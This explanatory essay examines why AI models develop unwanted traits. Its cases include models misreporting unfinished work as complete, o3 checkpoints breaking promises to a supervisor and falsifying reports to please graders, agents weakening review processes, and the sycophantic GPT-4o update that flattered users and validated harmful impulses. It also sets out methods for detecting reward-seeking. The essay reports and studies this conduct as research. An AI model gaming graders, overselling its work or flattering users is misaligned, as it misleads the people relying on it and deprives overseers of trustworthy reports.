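Unit tests rarely show whether a model has finished a large, loosely specified job. Someone has to inspect the work, and a hurried person or an AI grader may rely on the model's own summary of it. Redwood Research's April 2026 essay *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes models that do less than they were asked and report success. It draws mainly on its author's experience with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6.

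In one case, the author asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to asynchronous code, which can switch to another job while it waits for one to finish. The model wrote new versions of most of the functions but did not make the program use them. The existing tests all passed because they still ran the old code. In its summary, the model described the old code as a deliberate way to keep the program compatible with earlier versions. It said it had not done the conversion only when the author asked.

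The essay blames poor incentives when models are trained on tasks that are hard to check. A model that attempts the most difficult part and visibly fails may score lower than one that skips it and writes a confident summary. The author calls the resulting tendency "apparent-success-seeking" and suspects that it is mostly a mixture of habits that scored well in training, with no single goal behind them.

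This is an informed guess by someone without access to the training. The model may also have misunderstood some tasks, or stopped because it was running out of space in its context window, the amount of text it can process at once. Opus 4.6, whose window is five times as large, left fewer tasks badly incomplete. The author also gives models unusually long and difficult tasks, which probably makes the problem more common.

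Overselling does occur in other people's work, however. In *Measuring Coding Agent Misalignment in the Wild* (2026), the research organisation Transluce examined transcripts of real coding sessions. According to Rogero, it found high rates of overselling and of weakening the processes that monitor or review the work. Nearly 2% of the transcripts contained flagrant or highly consequential cases.

A reward based only on unit tests does not depend on the summary, so it cannot directly favour a misleading one. Overselling could still spread if it often accompanied code that passed. Otherwise, the more likely source is a grader that read the summary and accepted its claims. If that grader was a person, this is another case of the approval gap. AI graders can make the same mistake. Redwood Research reports that AI reviewers often missed cheating when the write-up was persuasive, and did better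 when instructed to look for the specific kind of cheating.

### Testing whether a model aims at the reward

A model might hard-code the three boiling times because similar programs passed their tests in training. It might also do so because it expects a grader to check only those three, which would be reward-seeking. The program and its score would be the same in either case.

The model's written reasoning sometimes helps distinguish them. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asked for a random odd number, but a stray block of text mentioned a grader that rewarded even ones. The model reasoned about the grader and answered "4". But models can also act on such expectations without writing them down, and their written reasoning often doesn't match what they do.

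The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), therefore tests behaviour. Researchers from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research changed what a model believed about its grader and measured whether its behaviour changed too.

They began with harmless matters of programming style. In Python, for example, a programmer can build a list with a compact expression called a comprehension or with a longer loop. The researchers generated thousands of documents, such as news articles and company memos, describing a world in which graders reward comprehensions but users prefer loops. They trained one copy of the model on these documents and another copy on documents with the two preferences swapped. Both copies then wrote programs, and the researchers calculated

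grader gap = C₁ − C₂

where C₁ is how often the first copy used comprehensions and C₂ is how often the second copy did. If the rates were 80% and 30%, the gap would be 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. The gap would be negative for a model that sided with users, and about zero for one that ignored both preferences.

The documents need to state both preferences. If they said only that graders reward comprehensions, a model that wanted to help users might assume that users like them too. Early experiments with a single preference produced this confusion. The documents also never describe a model following the grader, because the model being trained could have imitated that behavior.

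The researchers trained the beliefs into the model because it might not believe claims in a prompt. It might also recognise the prompt as a test and give the answer it thought the evaluators wanted.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of an open model, one to please the grader, one to please the user and one to please the developer. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version favoured. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader, perhaps because the original model already did and the training had not fully overcome that tendency.

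They also tested models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on unit tests. One had an average grader gap on comprehensions of 86 points, compared with 33 for the same model without that training. Another had a gap of 15 points, compared with 2 without the training. The documents did not mention the cheating these models had learned, so learning to cheat seems to have made them more responsive to graders in general.

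### What the test found for o3

The main experiment used four checkpoints, or saved versions, from a reinforcement-learning run for o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. Højmark and colleagues tested three features of programming style on 14 sets of coding tasks. As training went on, the model increasingly followed the grader when it conflicted with users, developers or a fictional European law. Its choices among the other three changed much less, so it had not simply become more obedient to everyone.

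The next experiment made the model choose between honesty and finishing a task. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain editing tool, but it could not complete the task without using that tool. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded completing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other set reversed these preferences.

| Checkpoint | Broke its promise when the grader wanted the task completed | Broke its promise when the grader wanted honesty | Difference |
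|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint had broken its promise close to 87% of the time before it saw the documents. The documents in which the grader wanted the task completed therefore changed little, and most of the difference came from those in which the grader wanted honesty. The late checkpoint could keep its promise, and usually did when it believed the grader would reward this. A second test, which pressured the model to falsify reports, produced a similar pattern.

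This is good evidence that these checkpoints became more reward-seeking. If later checkpoints had only absorbed the documents better, their choices between users, developers and the law should have shifted more as well. The researchers checked several other explanations and found none adequate.

However, the results come from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks. They do not show how strongly the released o3, which had further training, responds to graders. Training on the documents may also have changed the model in ways the researchers did not look for.

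Højmark and colleagues report supporting evidence from Anthropic. In about 5% of the training episodes Anthropic sampled, Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity showed signs that the model was aware of a grader, including in some episodes where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, suppressing the internal representation of a grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward. Awareness of a grader is weaker evidence than the contrastive test, because a model may know about a grader without trying to please it.

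### Reward-seeking and emergent traits

No developer asked o3 to put graders ahead of users, so its reward-seeking is an emergent trait. The selection mathematics can explain how it spread, since trying to satisfy the grader earns a high score on many kinds of task. But once a model has this trait, training no longer has to select for each fault separately. The model can oversell its work in a situation that training never covered, if it expects that to impress the grader.

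"Emergent" is a less complete description of the output when the model is seeking reward. When a model hard-codes its answers only out of habit, the developer did not choose that behaviour, and neither did the model in any strong sense. A reward-seeking model selects the behaviour because of what it believes about the grader, so those beliefs are part of the explanation, even though the developer still did not specify the result.

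Reward-seeking and reward hacking can also occur separately. As Højmark and colleagues point out, a model may have a fixed habit of skipping difficult tests without considering the reward. A reward-seeking model may behave well if it believes the grader rewards good behaviour. Its answers could be accurate and its code sound, so a developer who looked only at the output would find nothing wrong.

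A model that skips difficult tests out of fixed habit should keep doing so even after learning that graders penalise it, while a reward-seeking model should stop. Fable 5.2's drop from 34% to 7% looks like reward-seeking, but a single added sentence cannot establish this. The sentence may have led the model to expect a grader that penalised cheating, or it may have suggested that the people running the test cared about honest behaviour. Telling these explanations apart would require a test in which the grader favours behaviour those people don't want, as Højmark and colleagues did with o3.

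## Emergent or designed: the GPT-4o update of April 2025

A developer may notice a trait that nobody asked for and release the model anyway. Users then encounter the trait because of the developer's decision as well as the training. Classifying the trait as either emergent or designed does not account for that decision, so it is more useful to distinguish four degrees of design.

| Degree | What the developer did | Example: a chatbot compliments everyone who asks about eggs |
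|---|---|---|
| Specified | Asked for the trait | A grading rule gave points for compliments |
| Foreseen side effect | Chose a reward while expecting it to encourage the trait | Staff expected user ratings to favour compliments and trained on them anyway |
| Noticed and kept | Did not expect the trait, but found it and left it in | Testers reported the compliments and the company released the model |
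| Removed | Did not expect the trait, and took it out after finding it | The company withdrew the model or changed the reward |

How far a trait counts as intended can change as the developer learns more about it. OpenAI noticed ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins after GPT-5.1 and left it alone, then removed the reward behind it a few months later. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o much more sycophantic, and withdrew it within days.

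OpenAI published a post-mortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a week after the release. Hill and Valentino-DeVries's *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025) gives a fuller and less flattering account, based on The New York Times's interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, some of whom spoke anonymously.

### A new signal in the reward

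GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model at the time. Each of its updates combined many small changes that engineers had tested separately. The April update included changes to memory, the freshness of the training data and the use of user feedback. One added a reward based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons.

OpenAI trains its models on a weighted combination of rewards for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. It believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also says that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers and probably amplified the shift.

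Each change had looked beneficial by itself. The exponential formula shows how changes that are harmless separately can be harmful together. Suppose that 10% of the starting model's answers are flattering, that flattery lowers an answer's reward by 0.15 points, and that the optimisation pressure k is 10. Training then reduces the share of flattering answers to about 2%. Now suppose that each of two changes raises the reward for flattery by 0.1 points. With either change alone, flattery still lowers the reward by 0.05 points, and its share falls from 10% to about 6%. With both, flattery raises the reward by 0.05 points, and its share rises from 10% to about 15%. These numbers are invented, since OpenAI has not published its weights.

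The accounts differ somewhat on the cause. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report a simpler diagnosis, that training gave too much weight to exchanges users had liked. OpenAI called its own explanation an early assessment. It is also unclear how new the thumbs data was. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (29 April), OpenAI described such data as something it already used to teach its models. The additional reward may have been the new part, rather than the data.

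A thumbs-up comes from the person who wrote the prompt, whereas contractors mostly rate answers to prompts they didn't write. *Sycophancy and the art of the model* (Lambert, 2025) quotes John Schulman, who co-authored the 2022 paper on over-optimisation. Schulman thinks sycophancy probably results when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answer. Lambert also wonders who regularly clicks thumbs-up. If enthusiastic people click more often, the reward will overrepresent their tastes.

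Lambert infers that OpenAI trained a reward model to predict users' clicks, and that this model was too easy to over-optimise. If so, some of the flattery could have come from reward-model error, and the rest from an approval gap, because users did like being flattered. To separate the two, OpenAI would need to compare the reward model's predictions with users' actual clicks on the flattering answers. It has not published such a comparison.

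Nobody seems to have specified that GPT-4o should flatter users. OpenAI's Model Spec, its public guidelines for model behaviour, explicitly discouraged sycophancy. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and Sharma, Tong and colleagues had shown in 2023 that human preferences can encourage it. But neither account describes anyone predicting that this particular reward would cause it. OpenAI also had no test for sycophancy in its launch process, although Anthropic had developed one in 2022. Sycophancy was therefore a foreseeable result of the training, but there is only weak evidence that OpenAI foresaw it.

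### The decision to release it

According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, engineers created many versions of the update, and OpenAI narrowed them down to a handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety. It then ran A/B tests, giving different versions to different groups of users and comparing the results. One version, which employees came to call HH, stood out. Users preferred its answers and, according to four employees, were more likely to come back to it daily.

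HH also did well in OpenAI's offline tests, which don't involve users. The evidence against it came from a "vibe check", in which experienced staff talk to a new model and judge whether it behaves as it should. Some thought HH felt off.

The accounts differ most on what these testers had noticed. OpenAI wrote that no tester had explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the Model Behavior team, which handled ChatGPT's tone, found HH too eager to validate users and keep them talking. Three employees said the team had created a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

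Both accounts could be true if the team discussed the problem in the channel but never recorded it as a formal objection. Each side also had a reason to prefer its own version. Employees who had raised doubts might remember their warnings as clearer than they were, and the company looked better if the warnings had been vague.

OpenAI chose to trust the users who had liked HH, and later said this was "the wrong call". It began releasing the update on 24 April and finished the next day. Sam Altman, its chief executive, announced that the update had "improved both intelligence and personality".

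If the Times's sources are right, OpenAI noticed the sycophancy and kept it. By OpenAI's own account, the company kept a version that its specialists had found odd without first finding out why, which would make it less responsible for the flattery, though it still chose to keep that version. OpenAI need not have wanted flattery in either case. It wanted a version that people preferred, as Meta did when it tuned Llama 4 Maverick for Chatbot Arena, and it had no measurement of the harm that satisfying this preference might do.

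Lambert finds the mistake understandable, because researchers learn to trust measurements over impressions, and HH did better on nearly every measurement. Lambert also suggests that HH may have been a better assistant in most conversations and failed mainly in personal reflection and debate. If so, an average over all users would have been accurate, but the problem would not have been visible in it.

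### The withdrawal and the version that replaced it

Complaints began right away. One user jokingly proposed opening a "soggy cereal cafe", and ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential". OpenAI acknowledged that the model had also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged people towards impulsive actions.

The complaints could be consistent with the A/B tests. A version can please most people slightly and annoy a minority a lot, and people who complain in public are not a random sample of users. Some users may also have enjoyed the praise at first and tired of it after a few days.

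OpenAI changed the system prompt late on Sunday 27 April to reduce the sycophancy, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about a day. This removed at least the sycophancy that HH had added, but it is only weak evidence that OpenAI had not intended it, because a company would also withdraw a deliberate feature that customers hated. Lambert was surprised by how many respected people in AI believed the sycophancy was deliberate, and instead blames a simple error in training and evaluation. The Model Spec supports this view, because OpenAI had already used it to tell its models to avoid sycophancy before anyone complained about HH.

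The accounts also describe the replacement differently. OpenAI called it an earlier version with "more balanced responses". Hill and Valentino-DeVries identify it as GG, an update from late March, and report that it was sycophantic too. They count it among the recent updates that Altman said on X had left ChatGPT "too sycophant-y and annoying". GG may well have been more balanced than HH but still too sycophantic.

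OpenAI did not go back further because it would have lost GG's improvements in mathematics, science and coding. That decision is a much clearer case of noticing a trait and keeping it than the release of HH. Altman had described the fault in public, and the company accepted it to keep those improvements.

Signs of trouble had appeared in March, when Altman and other leaders received emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe to them. Altman asked colleagues to investigate. The Times later found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including nine who went to hospital and three who died. These cases do not establish that ChatGPT caused the crises. If sycophancy contributed, it probably came mostly from versions other than HH, which was available for only about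 four days.

OpenAI announced that it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process, and committed to blocking a launch over a model's personality or other behaviour even when A/B tests looked good. These changes matter for judging later models because, after April 2025, OpenAI could hardly claim that it had not foreseen what rewarding users' approval might do.

### Warmth after GPT-5

GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025. It was less validating and more likely to challenge delusional thinking, but some users found it cold and felt they had lost a friend. OpenAI had planned to retire GPT-4o when it launched GPT-5. After protests, it kept GPT-4o available to paying users, according to *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

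OpenAI then made its newer models friendlier on purpose. It developed GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 with users who had preferred GPT-4o's warmth in mind, and it let people choose styles such as "friendly" and adjust the level of enthusiasm. If this warmth brought extra sycophancy, that would be a foreseen side effect, because the company had already seen how a more pleasing model could go wrong. But a model can be friendly without agreeing with false claims, and OpenAI had reported no increase in flattery when it first made GPT-5 warmer.

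OpenAI finally retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. Users begged Altman to keep it, and some tried to build their own copies using OpenAI's API, which still offered the model. By OpenAI's figures, 0.1% of ChatGPT users still used GPT-4o every day, which Quiroz-Gutierrez estimates at about 100,000 people. The figure probably understates the model's appeal, since OpenAI had promised to keep it only for paying users.

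These users were not asking for HH, which had been gone for more than nine months. They had used the model for a long time and knew the alternatives, so their protest is better evidence of lasting attachment than a thumbs-up, but it doesn't show whether the attachment was good for them. A clinical psychologist told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a friendly chatbot could help isolated people practise social skills, but that some users might grieve for it as they would for a friend.

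### Return visits as a measure of success

Another argument that the sycophancy was designed is based on how OpenAI measured success. In early 2023, the company hired an audience-measurement firm to track how often people used ChatGPT. Nick Turley, now the head of ChatGPT, told the Times that this was controversial among colleagues who cared more about impressive research. By April 2025, the rate at which people returned daily or weekly had become an important measure.

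If people return more often to a chatbot that flatters them, a company that picks the version with the most return visits will tend to pick one that flatters. If the company knows this, the flattery is a foreseen side effect of its choice, and the company cannot call it an accident just because it would have preferred to get the visits some other way. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that training chatbots to keep people coming back was risky, and that some of the harm "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

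Lambert disputes the idea of a company training its model to be addictive. Leading figures in training model behaviour at several AI companies told Lambert that they weren't thinking about retaining users at all. They were busy with other problems, such as making models answer sensitive questions appropriately. OpenAI also pays more to run its models when people use them more.

The trainers' account is compatible with the Times's reporting, because return visits can shape a model without entering its training reward. Choosing between finished versions is a form of best-of-N selection, applied to whole models instead of answers. Suppose five versions differ at random and the company releases the one with the highest return rate. If the rates are normally distributed, the released version's rate will on average be about 1.2 standard deviations above the mean. If return rates and sycophancy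 have a correlation of 0.5, that version will also on average be about 0.6 standard deviations more sycophantic than the mean, even if the people who trained it never considered return visits.

OpenAI looks at usage patterns in its A/B tests, but it has not said how large the difference in usage was or how much it counted in favour of HH. HH also differed from other versions in many ways, so users may have come back for better answers as well as for praise.

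In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), published that August, OpenAI wrote that its goal was not to hold people's attention, and that it cared more about whether they had done what they came for than about time spent or clicks. It also said it tracked whether people returned daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that ChatGPT was useful. It added that, after the April update, it had changed how it used feedback and was working on better measures of long-term usefulness.

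This defence has some merit. In the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, the impulsive self can prolong a session, but the reflective self decides whether to visit. A return visit is therefore better evidence of value than a long session. The defence fails to the extent that people open ChatGPT out of habit or loneliness, without weighing what they will get from it.

OpenAI had some evidence of such a problem. With researchers at MIT, it analysed survey responses from more than 4,000 users and followed 981 people as they used ChatGPT daily for a month. On average, the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes. Heavy use may have harmed them, or people who were already struggling may have used ChatGPT more. Either way, frequent use is weak evidence that someone is doing well.

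In October 2025, according to four employees, Turley declared a "Code Orange" and wrote to employees that the safer version of ChatGPT was not connecting with users. The accompanying goals included a 5% increase in daily users by the end of the year. Because the sycophantic version from April had done well on the same kind of measure, OpenAI had reason to check whether a gain in visits came from flattery. The target is not evidence that OpenAI asked for sycophancy, since it could also pursue that goal with better search or coding.

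### The lawsuits

Lawyers have gone further and argued that OpenAI wanted the sycophancy. In Tech Justice Law's *Amended Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2025), the plaintiff Jacob Irwin alleges that OpenAI deliberately made ChatGPT addictive and sycophantic. In June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue the company. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) calls sycophancy a "design feature" and alleges that OpenAI created it to prolong conversations, which supply training data and encourage people to pay for subscriptions.

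These are allegations, and Florida's public evidence for a deliberate purpose is thin. The state cites a Washington Post analysis of 47,000 conversations in which ChatGPT told users "yes" about ten times as often as "no". It is impossible to tell how much of this was sycophancy without knowing how often "yes" was the right answer. Florida also quotes OpenAI's admission that GPT-4o had become "overly supportive but disingenuous", but OpenAI was describing what it considered a failure.

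Florida makes its claims about OpenAI's purposes "upon information and belief", a legal phrase for what a plaintiff believes but does not know first-hand. The state's claim that OpenAI squeezed months of safety testing into a week concerns the original launch of GPT-4o in 2024, not the April 2025 update.

Internal records could provide better evidence. On 12 June 2026, a coalition of 42 state attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI for documents about how it keeps users engaged and about ChatGPT's sycophancy, according to Harvey's *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* (2026). OpenAI said it was cooperating, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026).

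Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October, alleging that it engineered ChatGPT to be agreeable so that users would trust it, then abused this trust by reinforcing delusions and giving dangerous advice (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). The complaints should not count as eight independent findings, because the states coordinated their suits, used the same lawyers and shared long identical passages (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). In November, California sued over allegedly deceptive safety claims (Scripps News, *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*, 2026). Oregon then sued over child safety (Campbell, *Oregon is the latest state to sue OpenAI over child safety*, 2026).

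OpenAI responded to the October suits mainly by pointing to protections such as parental controls, reminders to take breaks and a version of ChatGPT for teenagers that it had introduced in August. It also said that outside experts review ChatGPT's behaviour and that teenagers use it for less than 15 minutes a day on average, according to AsiaOne's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026). A researcher at Common Sense Media, a group that reviews technology for children, questioned whether OpenAI knows which of its users are teenagers. OpenAI's most relevant answer to the charge that it built agreeableness into ChatGPT is still its 2025 explanation that the update had unintended side effects.

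The states' second claim, that the harms were foreseeable, requires less proof of motive, according to the allegations reported in Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). The states would need something like an instruction or a grading rule that asked for sycophancy to show that OpenAI specified it, and neither account of the April update mentions one. They could use the testers' doubts about HH, Altman's remark about the previous updates and the decision to return to GG as evidence that OpenAI knew about the risk. If the law holds a company responsible for a known fault that it leaves in place, the months after the withdrawal could matter more than the four days before it.

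## How to tell the cases apart

Internal records may show that a company asked for a trait, but they explain little about traits that nobody wrote down. Suppose a chatbot ends nearly every answer with an offer of more help, as the padded egg answer ended by offering recipes. The contractors who wrote its first examples may have been polite, or the system prompt may include an instruction to be friendly. The reward model may have wrongly scored offers as helpful, or raters may really like them. Each cause produces the same closing sentence, so reading more answers won't show which one is responsible.

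Even a full record of the raters' choices would not show why a rater picked the answer with the offer. The rater may want offers, or may have wrongly taken the offer as a sign of a thorough answer.

### Why choices do not reveal wants

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour alone cannot settle such questions. They model a person as a reward function, which is what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions, with all the person's biases. An observer sees only the actions. Any behaviour is compatible with any reward function, because one can always define a planner that produces that behaviour whatever the person wants. More observation doesn't help, since the result holds even if the observer knows what the person would do in every situation.

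A rater who always picks the offer may like offers and choose what they like. They may also dislike offers and reliably choose what they dislike, or have no preference and pick offers by reflex. The last two explanations sound absurd, and the obvious response is to prefer the simplest one.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring simpler explanations doesn't help either. They measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes it. Reversing both the wants and the planner adds very little to the program, so the perverse explanation is about as simple as the sensible one. The reflex explanation is close to the simplest possible, because it describes only the behaviour. A realistic explanation also has to specify the person's biases. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for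 goods, and a realistic explanation would have to state the size of this effect for each product. They conjecture, but don't prove, that realistic explanations are more complex, and their proofs about simplicity assume a reasonable programming language.

The difficulty also appears in a slightly extended version of the formula for reward models:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(c · (u(A) − u(B)) + b)

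Here u is how much the rater wants an answer, c is how consistently the rater acts on those wants, and b is the pull of a misleading appearance. If 60% of raters choose the offer, the expression in the outer brackets is about 0.4. Raters may prefer the offer by 0.4 points (c = 1, b = 0), or they may have no preference but be misled by its appearance (b = 0.4). An ordinary reward model fixes c = 1 and b = 0, so it counts every systematic mistake as something raters want.

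Armstrong and Mindermann do not conclude that the task is hopeless. People constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and these judgements often agree. People must therefore share some assumptions that cannot be learned from observation, which Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions. One candidate is that people are roughly rational and depart from rationality in limited ways. An algorithm could start from that assumption and use data to learn what those departures are.

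Another reply is to examine how a person decides. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who holds a very strong hand at poker against Bob and calls his bet. She may want to win the money, or she may be attracted to Bob, judge from his confident play that he has an even better hand, and call in order to lose. She calls either way, but in the first case she estimates the odds from the cards, and in the second from Bob's behaviour. An observer who could follow her reasoning would know which goal she had, provided they interpreted each step correctly.

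The nearest equivalent for raters is to ask for their reasons. Bharadwaj and colleagues required most of their participants to justify each choice in writing. These reasons are useful evidence, but people are only partly aware of their own biases.

The theorem is less of an obstacle to diagnosing reward-model error, because a developer can compare scores with votes without a theory of what people want. Diagnosing an approval gap does require such a theory if quality means what raters really want. The usual assumption is that time, information and experience mostly correct people's mistakes without changing what they want. This assumption is normative, and in some cases it will be false.

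### Ruling out causes other than the reward

The developer first has to count the closing offers. When OpenAI announced *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026), it said that problems of tone, relevance and flow "don't always show up in benchmarks", and closing offers are one such problem. The following counts are invented to illustrate versions of one model answering the same questions.

| Version | Answers that end with an offer |
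|---|---|
| After pretraining | 3% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 20% |
| After training for reward | 90% |
| Final model without its system prompt | 85% |

In this case, most of the increase happened during training for reward. If the share had already been 88% after supervised fine-tuning, imitation would have been enough to explain it. If the share had dropped a lot without the system prompt, that would have suggested the prompt was the cause. The developer should also ask the model to stop making offers. If it stops, it was able to answer without them.

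Lack of ability matters more for factual errors. A model that agrees with a false claim may be flattering the user, or it may not know the answer. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* separates the two by whether the error depends on the user's opinion. If the model gives the same wrong answer to a neutral question, it doesn't know the answer, and rewarding agreement less would not fix that.

Where a trait appears can also help identify its cause. OpenAI reasoned that if the mentions of goblins had come from a broad internet trend, they would have been spread fairly evenly across ChatGPT instead of clustering under the Nerdy personality.

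Counting how often a habit appears after each training stage can mislead if developers train new models on earlier models' answers. A habit that is common after supervised fine-tuning may come from examples written by an earlier model that learned it from its reward. The developer therefore needs to know who or what wrote the examples.

At this stage the developer can also check whether anyone asked for the trait. A published document such as OpenAI's Model Spec can show that a trait contradicts the company's stated policy, as sycophancy did. It is less useful for small habits it doesn't mention, so the developer also has to read the grading rules and the instructions to raters. None of these checks shows which reward produced the offers, or why.

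### Comparing the reward with fresh votes

The next step is to write pairs of answers that differ only in the closing offer, as Bharadwaj and colleagues did for five other features. The developer scores each pair with the reward model and asks new raters which answer they prefer. With 400 independent votes, the standard error is 2.5 percentage points, small enough to distinguish a 60% preference from an even split but not a 52% preference. A style-controlled regression on existing votes needs no new votes, but it cannot fully separate the effect of the offer from the effects of other features that accompany it.

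The size of the preference matters as well as its direction. If the reward model scores the offer 1.1 points higher, the Bradley–Terry formula implies that 75% of people should choose it. If only 60% do, the reward model has the direction right but exaggerates the preference, and training will make offers more common than an accurate reward model would. This comparison only works if nobody has rescaled the scores.

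The new raters also need to resemble the original ones. For four of their features, Bharadwaj and colleagues recruited experienced participants from the United States and the United Kingdom, who judged at most three pairs per study and took about three or four minutes on the task. If a reward model learned from busier people in other countries, its disagreement with these raters could come from a difference between the two groups.

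OpenAI's audit of the goblins instead compared answers the model had produced during training. These answers may have differed in other ways, so the comparison is less controlled than one between rewritten pairs. But it used the answers that training had rewarded, and it could pick out one reward among several.

Neither method can show whether the raters chose well. Both also compare single answers, so they can't detect any annoyance caused by repeated offers.

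### Changing the conditions of the vote

The developer can look for an approval gap by randomly assigning raters to different conditions. One group might read each pair once, another might take as long as it likes, a third might read 20 answers in a row, and a fourth might use the answers to boil an egg before voting. If support for the offers drops only among raters who read 20 answers, the problem is repetition. If it drops among raters who have more time, hurry is the more likely cause. For questions with a right answer, the developer can give raters search tools or recruit experts.

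How researchers prompt people to reconsider can influence the result. Armstrong and Mindermann cite experiments on a puzzle about choosing between gambles, in which some participants changed their minds after the researchers argued for one answer. Even the order of survey questions can change how people describe their values. If a developer tells raters that offers are manipulative and then finds that the raters dislike the offers, the developer may have measured the effect of the argument. It is safer to give people relevant facts and let them draw their own conclusions.

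Users can also vote too early for their votes to reflect the consequences. The developer could give randomly chosen users a version without offers of more help for a month, then ask both groups whether they had finished what they came to do and whether they wanted to keep their version. Conversation length would be a bad measure, since these offers invite another message. Even good measures are slow to collect, and everything else that happens during the month affects them.

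A month of use might also change what people want. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a system that shows people manipulative advertisements and concludes from their purchases that they like the products. In their definition, a system overrides a person's preferences when it puts the person in a situation where their behaviour serves those preferences badly. To apply this to a chatbot, the developer needs evidence of users' preferences from outside that situation, so it should ask them what they want before the month begins. The definition is so broad that, as Armstrong and Mindermann concede, it also covers a system that merely fails to make someone more rational.

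### Raising the pressure and removing a reward

Best-of-N selection takes little compute and can show what stronger training would do. The developer can try it with N = 1, 4, 16 and 64 and have people judge the selected answers without knowing N. If reward rises as N increases but approval falls, the reward model overrates the answers it scores highest. If reward and approval both rise while quality falls by a stated standard, the problem is an approval gap. The share of answers with an offer could rise in both cases, so the developer has to measure approval and quality as well as that share.

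The test is more convincing when the prediction is made beforehand. In the best-of-N test in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, a prediction based on one model's answers held for a different model, so the pattern did not depend on a single model. However, best-of-N tests only answers that a model already gives, and it can exaggerate the effect of very small differences in reward.

The most direct evidence that a reward caused a trait comes from retraining the same model without the reward. Training with and without the reward each needs more than one run, because chance differences can make identical models develop differently, as they did in Zhong's experiment with self-rating models. The developer also has to change one thing at a time. OpenAI both removed the reward that favoured goblins and filtered creature words out of its training data, so a later decline in goblins would not show which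 change caused it.

Rewards can also have an effect only in combination. In the invented example of two changes to GPT-4o's reward, flattery became more common only when both were present. Removing either one would have stopped the increase, so a developer who tried removing only one would have blamed that change alone. Training four versions, with neither change, each change separately, and both together, would show that the increase required both. Four full training runs are expensive, so developers may have to use smaller models and hope that the result carries over.

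Retraining does not show why the reward favoured the trait or whether the model has learned to aim at the reward. The second question requires a contrastive test like the one on o3.

### Reading the results together

The table gives invented results for three diagnoses of the closing offers.

| Measurement | Reward-model error | Approval gap | Informed preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward lead for the answer with the offer | 1.1 points | 0.4 points | 0.4 points |
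| Votes for the offer after one reading | 50% | 60% | 60% |
| Votes for the offer after a month of use | 50% | 35% | 60% |
| Answers with an offer after retraining without this reward | 20% | 20% | 20% |

The last row is the same in all three cases because the reward produced the offers whether or not people liked them. The votes are what distinguish the diagnoses. In the last column, people know the offers well and still want them, so there is no error to correct.

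The reward could also come from a rubric that gives a point for inviting further questions. If an AI judge applies the rubric correctly, the model makes these invitations because the rubric rewards them. This is a specification error if the designers wanted to measure helpfulness, and intended optimisation if they wanted longer conversations. No experiment on the model can distinguish the two, because the rubric and the answers are the same in both cases. The developer has to ask the designers or read what they wrote at the time.

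Real results will often have both causes. Suppose the reward lead is 1.1 points, 60% of people choose the offer after one reading, and 45% choose it after a month. On the Bradley–Terry scale, these votes correspond to leads of about 0.4 and −0.2. Reward-model error then accounts for about 0.7 of the 1.3-point difference between the reward lead and the lead after a month, and the approval gap accounts for the other 0.6.

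This arithmetic is less precise than it looks, because people with more experience may choose more consistently, which raises c in the extended formula. If support for the offer rose from 60% to 70%, they might want it more, or they might want it just as much and make fewer careless choices. A shift from majority support to majority opposition is stronger evidence that their preferences changed, because greater consistency cannot reverse a preference.

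### What auditors can find

Anthropic tested whether investigators could discover such a trait and its origin without being told what to look for. In its auditing game, four human teams investigated a model that Anthropic had trained to exploit biases in reward models and hide that it was doing so. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) built a public version from Llama 3.3 70B and described its training in detail in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*.

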